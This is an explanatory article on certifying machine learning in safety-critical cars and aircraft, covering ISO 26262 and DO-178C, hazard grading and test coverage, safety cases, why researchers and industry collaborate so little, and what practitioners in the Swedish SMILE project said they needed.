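# The gap between academic research and industrial practice in the safety assurance of machine learning

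## What must be shown before machine learning can be used where failure can injure people?

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment, such as a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls, a railway signal or a ventilator. Before such a system goes into use, its maker has to establish justified confidence that it is acceptably safe, a process called safety assurance. This often ends in certification, in which an authority or independent third party confirms in writing that a product or process meets specified requirements. No system is free of risk, so assurance depends on how much risk is acceptable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats a system as safe once its risk, which depends on how often harm occurs and how severe it is, falls below what society tolerates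 in that setting.

Most safety assurance rules predate machine learning. A machine learning component gets its behaviour from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Engineers want such components mainly for perception, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. Researchers have published a great deal on how to test, verify and explain them. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, with an emphasis on transport, and concluded that no certification method for machine learning software yet existed. The gap between research and practice is that researchers have published many more methods than an assessor will accept as evidence.

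### From a hazard to a tested line of code

The main standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars is ISO 26262, first published in 2011. Becker, Arthur and Brewer (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System*, worked through its opening steps for the US road safety regulator. The brake system they assessed contains no machine learning. It responds to the driver's pedal and to requests from other systems in the car, such as automatic emergency braking.

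The team first identified nine hazards for the vehicle as a whole. The two that matter most for automatic braking are the car slowing when it should not and not slowing enough when it should. They then scored each hazard on three scales, using driving situations from a list of 201 that combined speed, road surface, road shape, manoeuvre, traffic and pedestrians. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, the likelihood of being in the situation, runs from E0 to E4. Controllability, the chance that the driver or others can avoid the harm, runs from C0 (easy) to C3 (difficult or impossible).

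A table in the standard converts the three scores into an integrity level, which sets how rigorous development must be, given how bad a failure would be. In cars this is the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Functions that need only ordinary quality management are graded "QM", below A. When all three class numbers are at least 1, their sum determines the grade. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything less gives QM. Losing control of the car's speed while braking hard in heavy traffic at medium speed scores S3, E4 and C3, which gives D. An unintended swerve during an evasive manoeuvre with heavy braking at high speed is just as deadly and hard to control, but it gets a B because such manoeuvres are rare (E2). Each hazard takes the grade of its worst situation, and both unwanted braking and insufficient braking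 were graded D.

Rating a hazard takes more judgement than the arithmetic suggests. Becker and colleagues' analysts could not agree on how controllable unintended acceleration would be. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (Van Eikema Hommes, 2016) gives a more worrying example, in which a car with adaptive cruise control engaged takes a tight motorway exit and may run into the car in front. The severity is S3, but the situation is rated only QM because exposure is low and drivers are assumed to be able to take over easily. It is unclear what evidence supports that assumption.

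Each hazard then leads to a safety goal, such as "Prevent insufficient braking and loss of braking under all vehicle operating conditions". The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, and so do the requirements that engineers derive from it. To derive them, Becker and colleagues looked for ways the brake's control unit could violate a goal. For example, it could fail to raise the hydraulic pressure when another system requests more braking on all wheels. Their analysis of the brake produced eight safety goals and 198 safety requirements.

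*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) reviews every software requirement in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. Under the standard, developers refine the safety requirements into software requirements, then into an architecture, then into small units of code. They check each stage against the one before, then test upwards from the units to the complete system. Engineers call this the V model. Verification checks whether the system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether the requirements are the right ones. The standard lists 83 methods for the software work, from coding guidelines to fault-injection tests, and recommends each more or less strongly depending on the ASIL.

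Suppose a software requirement is to start the pump within 50 milliseconds if a valid braking request arrives, the car is moving and the pump reports no fault. A programmer writes a few lines of code to meet it. A reviewer can check those lines against the requirement, and a tester can derive test cases from it. This is traceability, a documented path from hazard to goal to requirement to code to test, and back.

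Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests have run. Statement coverage requires every line to run at least once, and a single test in which all three conditions hold may achieve it. Branch coverage needs a second test, in which the pump does not start. The most demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests that show each condition can change the outcome by itself. For three conditions that takes four tests, one with all three true and three with a different condition false each time. If tests derived from the requirements do not run some of the code, either a test is missing or the code does something that is not required.

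Assessors examine all this evidence. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) explains that some work inside the developing organisation and others come from independent certification bodies. ISO 26262 is voluntary, however. According to Van Eikema Hommes, US law requires carmakers to certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which set performance tests for the finished vehicle but do not regulate the development process.

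### The same chain in an aircraft

In aviation, regulators give the approval themselves. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) summarises European rules as requiring that aircraft systems safely perform their intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. For software, applicants usually show this by following DO-178C, an industry document. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognised it in 2013 as a means of compliance, a method the regulator accepts for showing that a rule has been met. Applicants may propose a different method.

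DO-178C assumes that the engineers of the wider system have already set the safety requirements. Its integrity levels, called Design Assurance Levels (DAL), run from E (lowest) to A (highest) and depend only on how bad the consequences of a software fault would be, regardless of how rare the fault is or how skilled the pilot is. The applicant has to supply plans, requirements, design descriptions, source code, verification results and problem reports, and must trace every requirement to code and every line of code back to a requirement. Testing must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level A, cover every outcome of every decision at level B, and cover every statement at level C.

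Both standards assume that software fails because somebody made a mistake, and that nobody can put a trustworthy probability on this, whereas engineers can estimate how often hardware will wear out or suffer a random fault. Yet Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, put the target for the most critical systems at around one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or 114,000 years. The standards therefore ask for rigour in development and infer from it that few mistakes remain. That inference can fail even for ordinary code. Van Eikema Hommes notes that most software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, which a program can implement perfectly.

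### What a pedestrian detector breaks

Becker and colleagues excluded faults inside the systems that send braking requests. Such a request could come from a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that engineers have trained on labelled camera images to detect pedestrians.

The highest levels of the safety analysis still work with machine learning. Unwanted and insufficient braking are still the hazards, and engineers can score them as before. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that "identify pedestrians" is also a good high-level requirement, since engineers can trace it to a hazard. The difficulty begins at the next level down, where someone has to specify what a pedestrian is.

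Nobody knows how to completely specify a task such as recognizing a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues cite psychological evidence that rules capture such human categories only in part and that examples are needed for the rest. A developer can use the rule that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall to throw out some false alarms, but that rule does not help a tester decide about a child half hidden behind a van, or a man pushing a wardrobe on a trolley. In practice, developers use the training images in place of a specification. These are a poor substitute because they are a finite sample of the unlimited range of inputs a specification would cover, and they may well include too few of the rare, dangerous ones. Training cannot serve as verification either, because it fits the network to the same examples that would be used to check it.

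Recognizing runways from an aircraft poses the same difficulty. Vidot and colleagues write that no text or model can define every way a runway may look to a camera in all weather and light. Developers would instead use millions of images, and would then have to describe the operational design domain (the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work) and show that the images represent it.

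Code review reveals little about a neural network's behaviour, because the source code only multiplies and adds, and would look much the same for a network trained on a different task. The behaviour depends on the weights, and Borg and colleagues count hundreds of millions of them in a large network. Reviewers cannot trace individual weights to requirements, so they cannot show that the network does everything required of it, or that it does nothing else. According to Vidot and colleagues, this leaves room for unintended behaviour that the usual activities can neither measure nor prevent. Retraining, even on the same images, can produce quite different weights, and an earlier assessment may then be of little use.

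Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but the result means little. The network executes the same instructions for nearly every image, so one photograph of an empty road can come close to full statement coverage even though it contains no pedestrians. Researchers have proposed replacements such as "neuron coverage", which counts how many of the network's internal units the tests have activated. Salay and Czarnecki think that such measures could serve the intent of the original ones. That seems optimistic, because coverage of ordinary code is informative when each branch has a documented purpose, which a neuron lacks.

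Under ISO 26262, developers are also expected to take every failed software test seriously, at every ASIL. In conventional software, they can remove every error on a known input, but a trained network nearly always gets some test images wrong. The standard allows a very low failure rate in hardware, where random faults are unavoidable, but makes no similar allowance for software.

Salay and colleagues examined the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that about 40% do not apply to a machine learning component at all. That figure gives a rule about reusing variable names the same weight as formal verification, although losing the rule would matter little. Salay and Czarnecki later produced a more informative estimate by weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and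 half of the testing methods are lost. With a specification but no readable model, three quarters of the verification methods are lost, but almost all of the testing methods remain. The pedestrian network has neither a specification nor a readable model, so neither case describes it.

These losses do not affect all machine learning equally. A small decision tree is readable, and branch coverage and MC/DC apply to it directly. Architectural protection also remains possible, such as using two differently trained detectors whose disagreement signals a possible error. Newer automotive standards address some of the missing steps, and an aviation standard for machine learning is in preparation.

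### Arguing for safety instead of following steps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The manufacturer has to explain why the system is safe. When it follows a prescribed process instead, it only has to show that it carried out the steps, and it relies on the standards committee's reasoning for why those steps make a product safe. For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the car brakes in time for people on urban roads in daylight. The supporting claims would be that the test images represent those roads, that the network misses few people in them, and that a radar detects most of the people the network misses. An assessor can challenge any of these claims, and can also ask whether together they support the top claim.

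ISO 26262 prescribes a development lifecycle, but it also requires a safety case. Salay and Czarnecki describe this safety case largely as an argument that the developers followed the lifecycle with adequate rigour, together with arguments that the lists of hazards and requirements are complete enough. When the lifecycle's steps don't fit the technology, following them is weak evidence of safety, and developers need other evidence. Safety cases are attractive for machine learning because they allow this, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Van Eikema Hommes observes that loosely prescriptive standards in general adapt easily to new technology, but that the safety they achieve may vary with the developers who apply them.

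### Who produces the evidence, and for whom

The people who might supply or judge such evidence work under different incentives. Machine learning researchers advance their careers by publishing, often on methods that beat earlier ones on a shared set of test data. The National Academies describe a research culture that looks for general-purpose solutions across many environments, whereas a safety engineer first wants to know the limits of the environment. Safety researchers also publish, but more often a hazard analysis, a pattern for a safety argument or a critique of a standard.

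Manufacturers earn money from products that reach the market, and are responsible when those products hurt someone. Their suppliers get paid for parts that meet the manufacturer's specification, which is a problem if nobody can write one. Assessors sell judgements, which are easier to defend when they rest on a clause in a published standard than on a recent conference paper. Regulators must answer to the public after an accident, and need rules they can apply equally to every applicant.

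Some of this research combines academic and industrial work or funding. Vidot and Gabreau work at Airbus and wrote their survey with colleagues from the University of Toulouse. Borg and colleagues come from an applied research institute, a university, an engineering firm and the truck maker Volvo. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues include someone from Exida, a certification company. Tambon and colleagues wrote their review at two Canadian universities, with funding from Bombardier, Thales, other aerospace firms and public sources. Academic and industrial work differ more sharply in whom they have to satisfy. A journal's referee can accept a method because it is new and promising, while an assessor has to decide whether its result is good enough for one particular vehicle or aircraft.

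## How thin is the collaboration between researchers and industry, and what keeps it thin?

Tambon and colleagues provide the most direct count. Of the 217 papers in their review of certification research, about 60% came from universities alone, about 32% from universities and companies working together, and about 8% from companies alone. In their results, they take these figures as a sign that industry has studied the subject well, but in their recommendations they describe the share of joint papers as "only around 32%" and call for closer partnership.

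The team searched seven databases, combining terms for machine learning with terms for safety assurance or for certification in transport. Most of the 13,464 hits were irrelevant. One thesis, for example, came up because its author had signed a declaration containing the words "I certify". The team removed duplicates and clearly unsuitable papers, and two reviewers independently screened the remaining 1,463. Both accepted 163, and they disagreed about 300, of which they accepted 86 after discussion. After reading the papers in full and scoring them, the team kept 213 and added four that were cited repeatedly in the selected papers. The reviewers disagreed so often that a different pair could easily have arrived at a somewhat different percentage.

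### Is a third a low share?

Newer counts cover fields related to certification rather than certification itself. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) extracts authors' employers from papers at two leading AI conferences. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) does the same for AI preprints (papers posted online before peer review), using a language model to sort the institutions. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers research on language processing, and *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) covers fairness in software. The closest to certification is *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024), which reviews work on structured arguments that a system can withstand deliberate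 attack.

| Research counted | Papers | Joint share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of machine learning, 2015–2020 | 217 | 32% | Tambon and colleagues |
| Two AI conferences, 2010–2023 | 20,549 | 9% | Yamauchi and Katsurai |
| AI preprints, 2025 | 28,370 with known affiliations | 26% | Maganur and Kejriwal |
| Language processing, 2000–2024 | 58,687 | 25% | *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* |
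| Software fairness | 95 | 14% | *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* |
| Security assurance cases, up to 2019 | 51 | at most 24% | *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* |

Certification research has the highest share in the table, at 32%, but this figure uses broader criteria than the others. Tambon and colleagues counted industrial grants as well as company authors as evidence of collaboration, while the other counts rely on authors' affiliations. Their own review would count as a joint paper under this rule, even though it is purely academic by affiliation, because aerospace firms helped to fund it through DEEL, a French-Canadian project on dependable and explainable learning. Without the grants, the 32% would probably be smaller, by an unknown amount.

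Among preprints whose affiliations Maganur and Kejriwal could classify, the joint share fell from about 30% in 2021 to 26% in 2025. But more than a third of the 2025 papers had no clear affiliation. The researchers checked 50 of the unclear papers from each year by hand and found that 30% of the 2025 sample were joint, against roughly 20% in 2021. If those samples are typical, the true share barely changed, from about 27% in 2021 to 28% in 2025.

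Maganur and Kejriwal nevertheless call collaboration "suppressed", because it is well below what would occur if every team drew its authors at random from one pool. If 80% of that pool is academic, a team of five has a 67% chance of including both academic and industrial authors (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵). Real fields are unlikely to come near that, since people mostly write papers with their immediate colleagues. The index sensibly corrects for growing team sizes, but a low value is weak evidence of a problem.

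### What co-authorship misses

A joint paper may contain nothing a safety engineer can use. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that academics led most of the joint conference papers, and that these papers did not differ significantly in content from other papers. The ten companies with the most joint papers were technology firms such as Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent, and none mainly made cars, aircraft or trains.

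The certification papers are closer to the subject, but not always by much. Tambon and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of them studied neural networks, and that the most common test data were MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square, CIFAR of tiny colour pictures of animals and vehicles, and ImageNet of larger photographs in thousands of categories. Researchers like the first two because experiments on them run quickly and need little computing power. Such data can show that a new idea works at all, but an assessor learns almost nothing from them about how a camera performs on a wet road at night. Only about a fifth of the datasets had a direct link to driving or aviation. Only 14 of the 217 papers proposed a way to certify a system directly, and most of the others solved one technical problem in a general setting.

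Companies may also have reasons for publishing that have little to do with their products. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people who work with crash and near-crash data at twelve organisations in the driverless-car field. None reported using outside safety data to design a vehicle. Several used public datasets for training, for benchmarks or to gain visibility. A company's name on a paper about a public dataset may therefore have very little bearing on what the company builds.

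These counts can also understate collaboration, because they all miss the engineer who reads a paper and applies its method, and the professor who advises a standards committee. People probably use co-authorship mainly because it is easy to count.

Tambon and colleagues recommend more partnerships because companies hold more realistic data. In the short term, they think researchers should adapt their methods to the constraints of one industrial partner at a time, which they consider more realistic than aiming for uniform standards. They name the DEEL project, which funded their work, as a model. They are therefore not neutral about it, but their argument makes sense. A single partner can supply images, requirements and a defined operating environment, which are most of what the digit experiments lack. The drawback is that when a method is fitted to one firm's camera under a confidentiality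 agreement, the next applicant's assessor cannot refer to it. In the long run, they want a common standard with clear criteria, which they believe will need experts from all the specialisms that now publish separately.

### Data as a competitive asset

Secrecy about data is the best-supported of the proposed causes. In 2023, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed industry insiders about why driverless-car companies share so little safety data. Earlier research had blamed a lack of expertise, the difficulty of moving huge files, privacy law and intellectual property. The insiders recognised many of these problems but thought companies could overcome them, and the researchers conclude that the obstacles often serve as pretexts. Everyone agreed that sharing would be useful, and participants said it was absurd for hundreds of companies to send test cars down the same streets to collect the same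 data.

The real objection to sharing the data was that competitors could learn too much from them. Engineers may set cars remotely to send back particular events, such as overtaking in a tunnel. They add the moments when a safety driver noted an uncomfortable swerve, then generate variations of the worst cases in simulation. From the finished collection, a competitor could work out which situations the company's system handles poorly and how the company goes about improving it. The interviewees regarded this knowledge as proprietary and as a competitive advantage for their employers. Sharing data was politically fraught even between departments of the same company.

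The sample of twelve people was small, came from one industry and was recruited through the researchers' own contacts. A larger and more varied group touched on the same problem in April 2024, when 38 people met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to discuss the safety of autonomous systems. Seventeen worked for companies, including Waymo, Bosch, Siemens, Nvidia and the aircraft developer Joby Aviation. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarises the discussions without attributing remarks to individuals. In a session on safety metrics, participants noted that industry tends to treat training data as "a competitive edge", and that this makes it harder to evaluate how well a model performs.

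Researchers outside the companies make do with substitutes. According to Sandhaus and colleagues, they reconstruct crashes from police reports, take footage of near-crashes from ordinary drivers' dashcams, or add strange objects to simulated roads. The National Academies also find that public datasets exist for only a few safety-critical applications.

Most of the remedies have been technical. Researchers have proposed federated learning, in which companies train a shared model without pooling their raw data, and blockchain systems for exchanging dashcam video. These make sharing easier, but they don't give a company a reason to share. Legal duties have not helped researchers much either. Sandhaus and colleagues describe American crash reports as text forms with too little detail to guide design, and note that the event recorders now compulsory in new European cars with higher-level automation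 do not capture the location or trajectory of an incident in detail. They suggest creating a shared virtual platform for dangerous road scenarios, where companies could describe a hazard without exposing the model that handles it, and using universities as trusted intermediaries. Airlines also compete, but they report incidents through systems designed not to punish the reporter. This is somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that secrecy about safety is partly a habit of a young industry.

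*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, argues that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from. On that view, publicly funded academics should do the work. This is hard to reconcile with insiders guarding safety data because it is valuable, unless the two groups mean different companies. A driverless taxi company cannot stay in business if its cars keep crashing, but the workshop also covered chatbots and clinical software. Public money can pay for research that companies neglect, but it will not by itself persuade them to release data they value.

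Even when a company is willing to work with a university, the two must agree on what they may publish. *Position: The Pre/Post-Training Boundary Should Govern IP in Industry-Academia ML Collaborations* (2026) describes a collaboration that lost months to this question before research could begin. This was a greater difficulty than money, access or scientific scope. The academics had to publish, the company wanted to protect models trained on its data, and lawyers who could not see the project's technical structure wrote the terms. The researchers joined the negotiation themselves and proposed specific wording. As its title indicates, the paper would base intellectual property terms on the boundary between pre-training, a model's initial general training, and the later training that adapts it. That may well save time, but the later training matters a great deal for safety evidence because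 a company's own road or flight data often enter there. A contract that kept that stage private would leave an assessor no better informed.

### What each community rewards

Researchers get academic credit more readily for new methods than for the engineering that fits an old method to a particular car. The evidence that this keeps collaboration thin is indirect. The National Academies find that machine learning researchers have focused almost entirely on how components perform in isolation, and that little academic literature deals with evaluating them within a larger system. The shortage of papers directly about certification fits this pattern. But researchers without access to a vehicle or its data would also end up studying isolated components, so this evidence cannot separate the effect of academic incentives from that of lack of access.

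The National Academies study puts more weight on culture. Its first finding is that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, a member of the study committee, explained at a public webinar that machine learning researchers generally care about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

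This can pull research in the wrong direction. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, and 95% of the pedestrians in the test images appear in daylight. The average miss rate is just under 2%. A new method that halves the daytime misses lowers the average to about 1.5%, which could be enough for a publication. But the detector still misses 20% of pedestrians at night, a problem a safety engineer would have wanted the team to work on first.

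The two groups also differ on where data come from. Machine learning researchers usually assume the data already exist, and Dietterich noted that training data are often a by-product of ordinary business. A safety engineer would specify which weather, lighting and road users the data must contain before collecting any.

The National Academies derive ten research gaps from these differences. Two concern data: better tools for specifying and collecting it, and more public benchmarks. Three concern learning. Researchers need algorithms that cope when conditions change, ways to stop a model relying on coincidences in its training data, and explanations of its predictions that do not take experts hours to produce. Two concern uncertainty. For example, a system that predicts the paths of every nearby cyclist needs a way to represent how uncertain its predictions are, and a way to check that this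 stated uncertainty is accurate. The last three concern evidence: verification that works for much larger networks, evaluation of complete systems throughout their lives, and metrics and guardrails for particular tasks and scenarios.

The benchmark proposal is the most interesting remedy because it would work with academic incentives. The ImageNet dataset showed that researchers will compete hard on a shared public problem. The committee wants new datasets that divide a task into scenarios, with the potential severity of harm specified for each. Researchers would then compete to keep risk below a set tolerance for every plausible mix of scenarios. In the invented example, a method that ignored night driving could no longer win, because one plausible mix would be a route driven mostly after dark.

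But such a benchmark needs data on rare and dangerous scenarios, and companies hold most of it. Aviation has a modest precedent in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Tambon and colleagues found that it had become a standard test problem for verification research, but found no equivalent for driving. Researchers chose it partly because it is simple enough to run experiments on, which suggests they will take up a realistic problem if somebody makes it public and manageable.

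### Different clocks

Universities and companies also work at different speeds, although nobody in this literature has measured how much collaboration this prevents. *Position*, for example, describes months of contract negotiation. The difference also shows in how they use data. Sandhaus and colleagues found that driverless-car developers draw on a continuous stream of data from their own vehicles, whereas academics usually publish results on a fixed dataset so that others can repeat them. By the time a paper appears, the company may have retrained its model several times.

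Companies can also change direction or close before a doctoral student finishes a thesis, leaving a long project without its industrial partner. The interviews took place amid layoffs at Waymo, the closure of the driverless-car venture Argo AI and cuts to the fleet of General Motors' Cruise.

Standards change more slowly than research or industrial practice. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar saw a conflict between waiting for a technology to mature before standardising it and leaving developers free to innovate. They also discussed safety cases that update automatically as new evidence comes in, partly because manual assessment cannot keep up with frequent software releases. One difficulty is that safety cases have no standard structure, and researchers disagree about whether software should evaluate the argument itself or whether the argument is mainly a way for people to communicate.

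### Liability

Fear of liability may stop some joint projects, but there is little evidence that it does. A company that invites researchers to look for weaknesses in its product may end up with a written record of defects it knew about, which its lawyers have reason to dislike. Participants in a Dagstuhl session on ethics remarked in passing, without citing cases, that companies may put managing liability ahead of maximising safety, for example by valuing compliance with a standard above a better design. They called for a safety culture that avoids blame and so encourages people to report problems.

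If the comments are right, liability also affects which research a company wants. A company that uses a method from a recognised standard has some legal protection, even if the method is mediocre. If it adopts a better method from a recent paper, it has no such protection and may have to explain in court why it departed from common practice. Researchers who want companies to use their work would first have to get it into a standard.

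### Closed standards and committee work

Outsiders find it hard to contribute to standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sells its standards, and the experts who draft them generally depend on their employers to cover their time and travel. A large manufacturer can absorb these costs more easily than a university department, and a researcher gets little academic credit for a clause that appears without an author's name. Drafts can also be difficult for outsiders to follow. When Tambon and colleagues surveyed the standards in progress, they singled out an ISO document on functional safety and AI as promising, but noted that little information about it was available.

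The Dagstuhl participants were more worried about who has influence inside the committees. They thought the interests of engineers conflicted with those of what they called corporate voices, and that some of the many standards for autonomous vehicles were poor. They wanted more people who care about quality to join. That puts the burden on individuals, and will appeal mainly to those whose employers count committee work as part of the job. Regulators can make it easier to contribute by publishing drafts for comment, as the European aviation regulator did with its first guidance on machine learning.

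None of this establishes how many researchers stay away because of cost. That explanation is plausible, but only a few remarks support it, and they are weaker evidence than the interviews on data secrecy.

### Too few people trained in both fields

Collaboration is easier if somebody on each side understands the other's work. *A Systematic Analysis of the Gap Between Academia and Industry Perspectives* (2024) used two questionnaires in India, one for undergraduate and postgraduate students at government-sponsored and leading private institutions who were preparing for job interviews, and one for industry experts who recruit such students. It found a substantial gap between what the students knew about machine learning and safety-critical systems and what the recruiters expected. *Reliability and Safety Engineering for Safety-Critical Systems in Computer Science* (Singh, 2021) had examined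 the mismatch between education and employment in safety engineering in Brazil and India.

Recruiters in most industries complain that graduates lack the right skills, so a skills gap like this is not surprising. Before blaming it for weak collaboration, we would want to know whether it is wider in this field than in database engineering, for example, and whether firms that hire people with both kinds of training then work more with universities. The survey compares students with recruiters, so we cannot use it to answer either question. It also concerns new graduates, who rarely decide whether a company shares its data with university researchers.

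The National Academies nevertheless treat training as central. Their committee wants a new engineering discipline in which machine learning researchers think about whole systems and safety engineers accept the peculiarities of learned components. Jonathan How of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, another member, told the webinar that companies should also retrain their existing engineers so that safety rules shape how they develop machine learning. That would work sooner than a new degree course, since experienced engineers already have some say over how a product is built.

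### Is industry simply ahead?

In all these explanations, researchers have something industry needs, but obstacles stop it getting through. Industry may instead be ahead, with universities unable to keep up. The Dagstuhl seminar's organisers took roughly this view, writing that they had invited so many engineers because industry strongly leads innovation in autonomous systems.

The main argument for collaboration is that companies have more data and vehicles. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in every 100,000 kilometres. A university with one test car that covers 20,000 kilometres a year will meet it about once in five years. A company with 500 such cars will meet it about a hundred times a year, and can instruct the whole fleet to look out for it. Academics cannot make up for this difference with better algorithms. The difference would also explain why the developers whom Sandhaus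 and colleagues interviewed did not use outside safety data in their designs.

Publication counts cannot show how thin the collaboration is. Only about 9% of the classified AI preprints from 2025 came from companies alone, but a company that regards its safety knowledge as an asset will not publish much of it. Attendance at one workshop does show how separately the two sides can work. Roughly 80 people took part in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI*, which drew up a research agenda for safe systems, and only two of them gave a company as their affiliation. The workshop mainly brought together academics with public grants and colleagues from related fields, so it is not a fair sample of the field.

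The engineers at Dagstuhl did not seem to be ahead of university researchers in showing that vehicles are safe, even if they were ahead in building them. Participants agreed that driverless cars still had no broadly accepted quantitative measure of safety and no standard set of test scenarios. They complained that companies specify operational design domains poorly and inconsistently. Engineers know how metal fatigues and how program logic fails, but participants saw no comparable theory of how learned models fail, and without one it is unclear what to test. They suggested gaining experience first in functions where a failure would do little harm.

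Participants also criticised a method they had seen companies use. A company drives a certain distance with a safety driver and no crashes, extrapolates from that record, and then continues without the driver. Some participants thought it irresponsible to test a car on the public in this way, while others argued that a company has to demonstrate driverless operation before it can sell it. A single crash also upsets the statistics, and the company will be tempted to argue that the crash was a freak event or that the next software version has fixed the cause. Participants proposed starting from the claims in a strong safety case and revising the confidence in each claim as evidence from the road comes in. This raises other mathematical problems, such as how to combine measurements that are not independent.

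A university can work on several of these problems without owning a fleet. It also has an advantage in judging how safe a car must be before it goes on sale, because its income does not depend on the answer. This advantage is smaller when manufacturers help fund the research, as they do in DEEL.

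## What do practitioners say they need?

Several research teams have asked practitioners, the people who develop, assess or approve safety-critical systems professionally, what they need. Most of these studies are European, and the most detailed ones are about cars.

### What Swedish vehicle makers asked for in 2017

SMILE was a joint project of the Swedish research institute RISE, the truck maker AB Volvo, the carmaker Volvo Cars and two engineering firms, QRTech and Semcon. Englund, Borg and Duran (2017) describe it in *SMILE* as a concept study meant to find out what stood in the way of using neural networks in automated driving and to plan later projects. The partners held six workshops, and researchers also reviewed 64 papers and surveyed 49 practitioners. Borg and colleagues reported the results of all three together.

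The workshops used a camera that detects animals on the road as their running example. The vehicle may hit an animal that the camera misses, or brake hard for one that isn't there and be struck from behind. Participants kept saying that the detector had to be robust. Formally, this means roughly that a component still works correctly with invalid inputs or under stressful conditions, but in the workshops it usually meant "something you can trust", which is too vague to be much use to a tester.

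The partners included a carmaker and a truck maker. A truck's camera sits much higher than a car's, so participants asked how far images from one could train a detector for the other. Nobody had a measure of how well a set of training images matches the place where a vehicle will operate. Participants also asked whether they could treat a wrong classification as a hardware failure, because ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for those. But random hardware faults have little to do with what is in front of the car, whereas a network that misses a deer at dusk will probably miss it in the next image too, and may well miss the next deer.

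Some participants wanted a formal or semi-formal notation for a neural network's safety requirements. Participants also wanted to know which accuracy measures to specify and what targets to set, although a good accuracy score does not by itself make a vehicle safe. They needed tools for managing a network throughout its life. Existing tools were suited to readable source code, and engineers were filling the gaps with immature tools of their own. Participants also wanted software to generate test cases, and simulations of situations too rare or dangerous to stage on a road.

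### What researchers had offered them

The SMILE team began its literature review with 14 papers and followed citations backwards and forwards until it had 64. Of these, 29 dated from 2002 to 2007 and mostly concerned neural networks in aircraft flight controllers. Another 25 dated from 2013 to 2016, when attention had moved to cars. The team sorted the problems in these papers into seven categories and the proposed solutions into five, then checked which solutions addressed which problems. Most addressed the opacity of neural networks or the vast number of possible inputs. None addressed how to specify requirements or how to fit learned and conventional components together, which the team called systems engineering.

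The way the team chose the papers partly explains researchers' apparent neglect of what industry needs. The team excluded papers that dealt with requirements engineering or software architecture but not with verification, validation or safety analysis, so they could easily have ruled out a paper that solved the requirements problem. The review does show that people working on verification had not solved the problem themselves.

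The survey ran in July and August 2017. Twenty of the 49 respondents worked mainly on cars, 14 in aerospace and five on railways. About 59% said their organisation found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features that use machine learning, and only 20% thought their organisation was well prepared for a future in which such work is common. Robustness was the challenge that most respondents called extremely important.

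Practitioners were less enthusiastic about the solutions researchers had been working on. The papers mostly proposed mathematical proofs, methods from control theory, or probabilistic methods such as estimating a network's uncertainty. Respondents rated simulated test cases the most promising, with 18 of the 49 calling them extremely promising, and put probabilistic methods last. The median ratings were fairly close, at "moderately" promising for simulation and "somewhat" promising for probabilistic methods on a five-point scale. None of the respondents considered themselves a machine learning expert, and ten gave no opinion on probabilistic methods.

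Simulation results are also hard to use without probabilistic methods. If a detector fails in 30 of 10,000 simulated crossings, an engineer still has to estimate how often it would fail on real roads and how uncertain that estimate is. Respondents may have been objecting to the kind of statistics they had seen in papers, or they may have found a simulated road easier to picture.

For the project's next step, the team chose a runtime monitor, which they called a safety cage. It is a separate mechanism that watches a learned component in operation and triggers a safe response. When the camera image looks unlike the training images, the cage hands over to conventional software, which might slow the vehicle down. Englund and colleagues hoped that the complicated network would then need only ordinary quality management, while the much simpler cage would meet the strict integrity level. That depends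 on the cage being simple, and recognising an unfamiliar image is itself a hard perception problem. SMIRK, a demonstrator of emergency braking for pedestrians, later used the idea.

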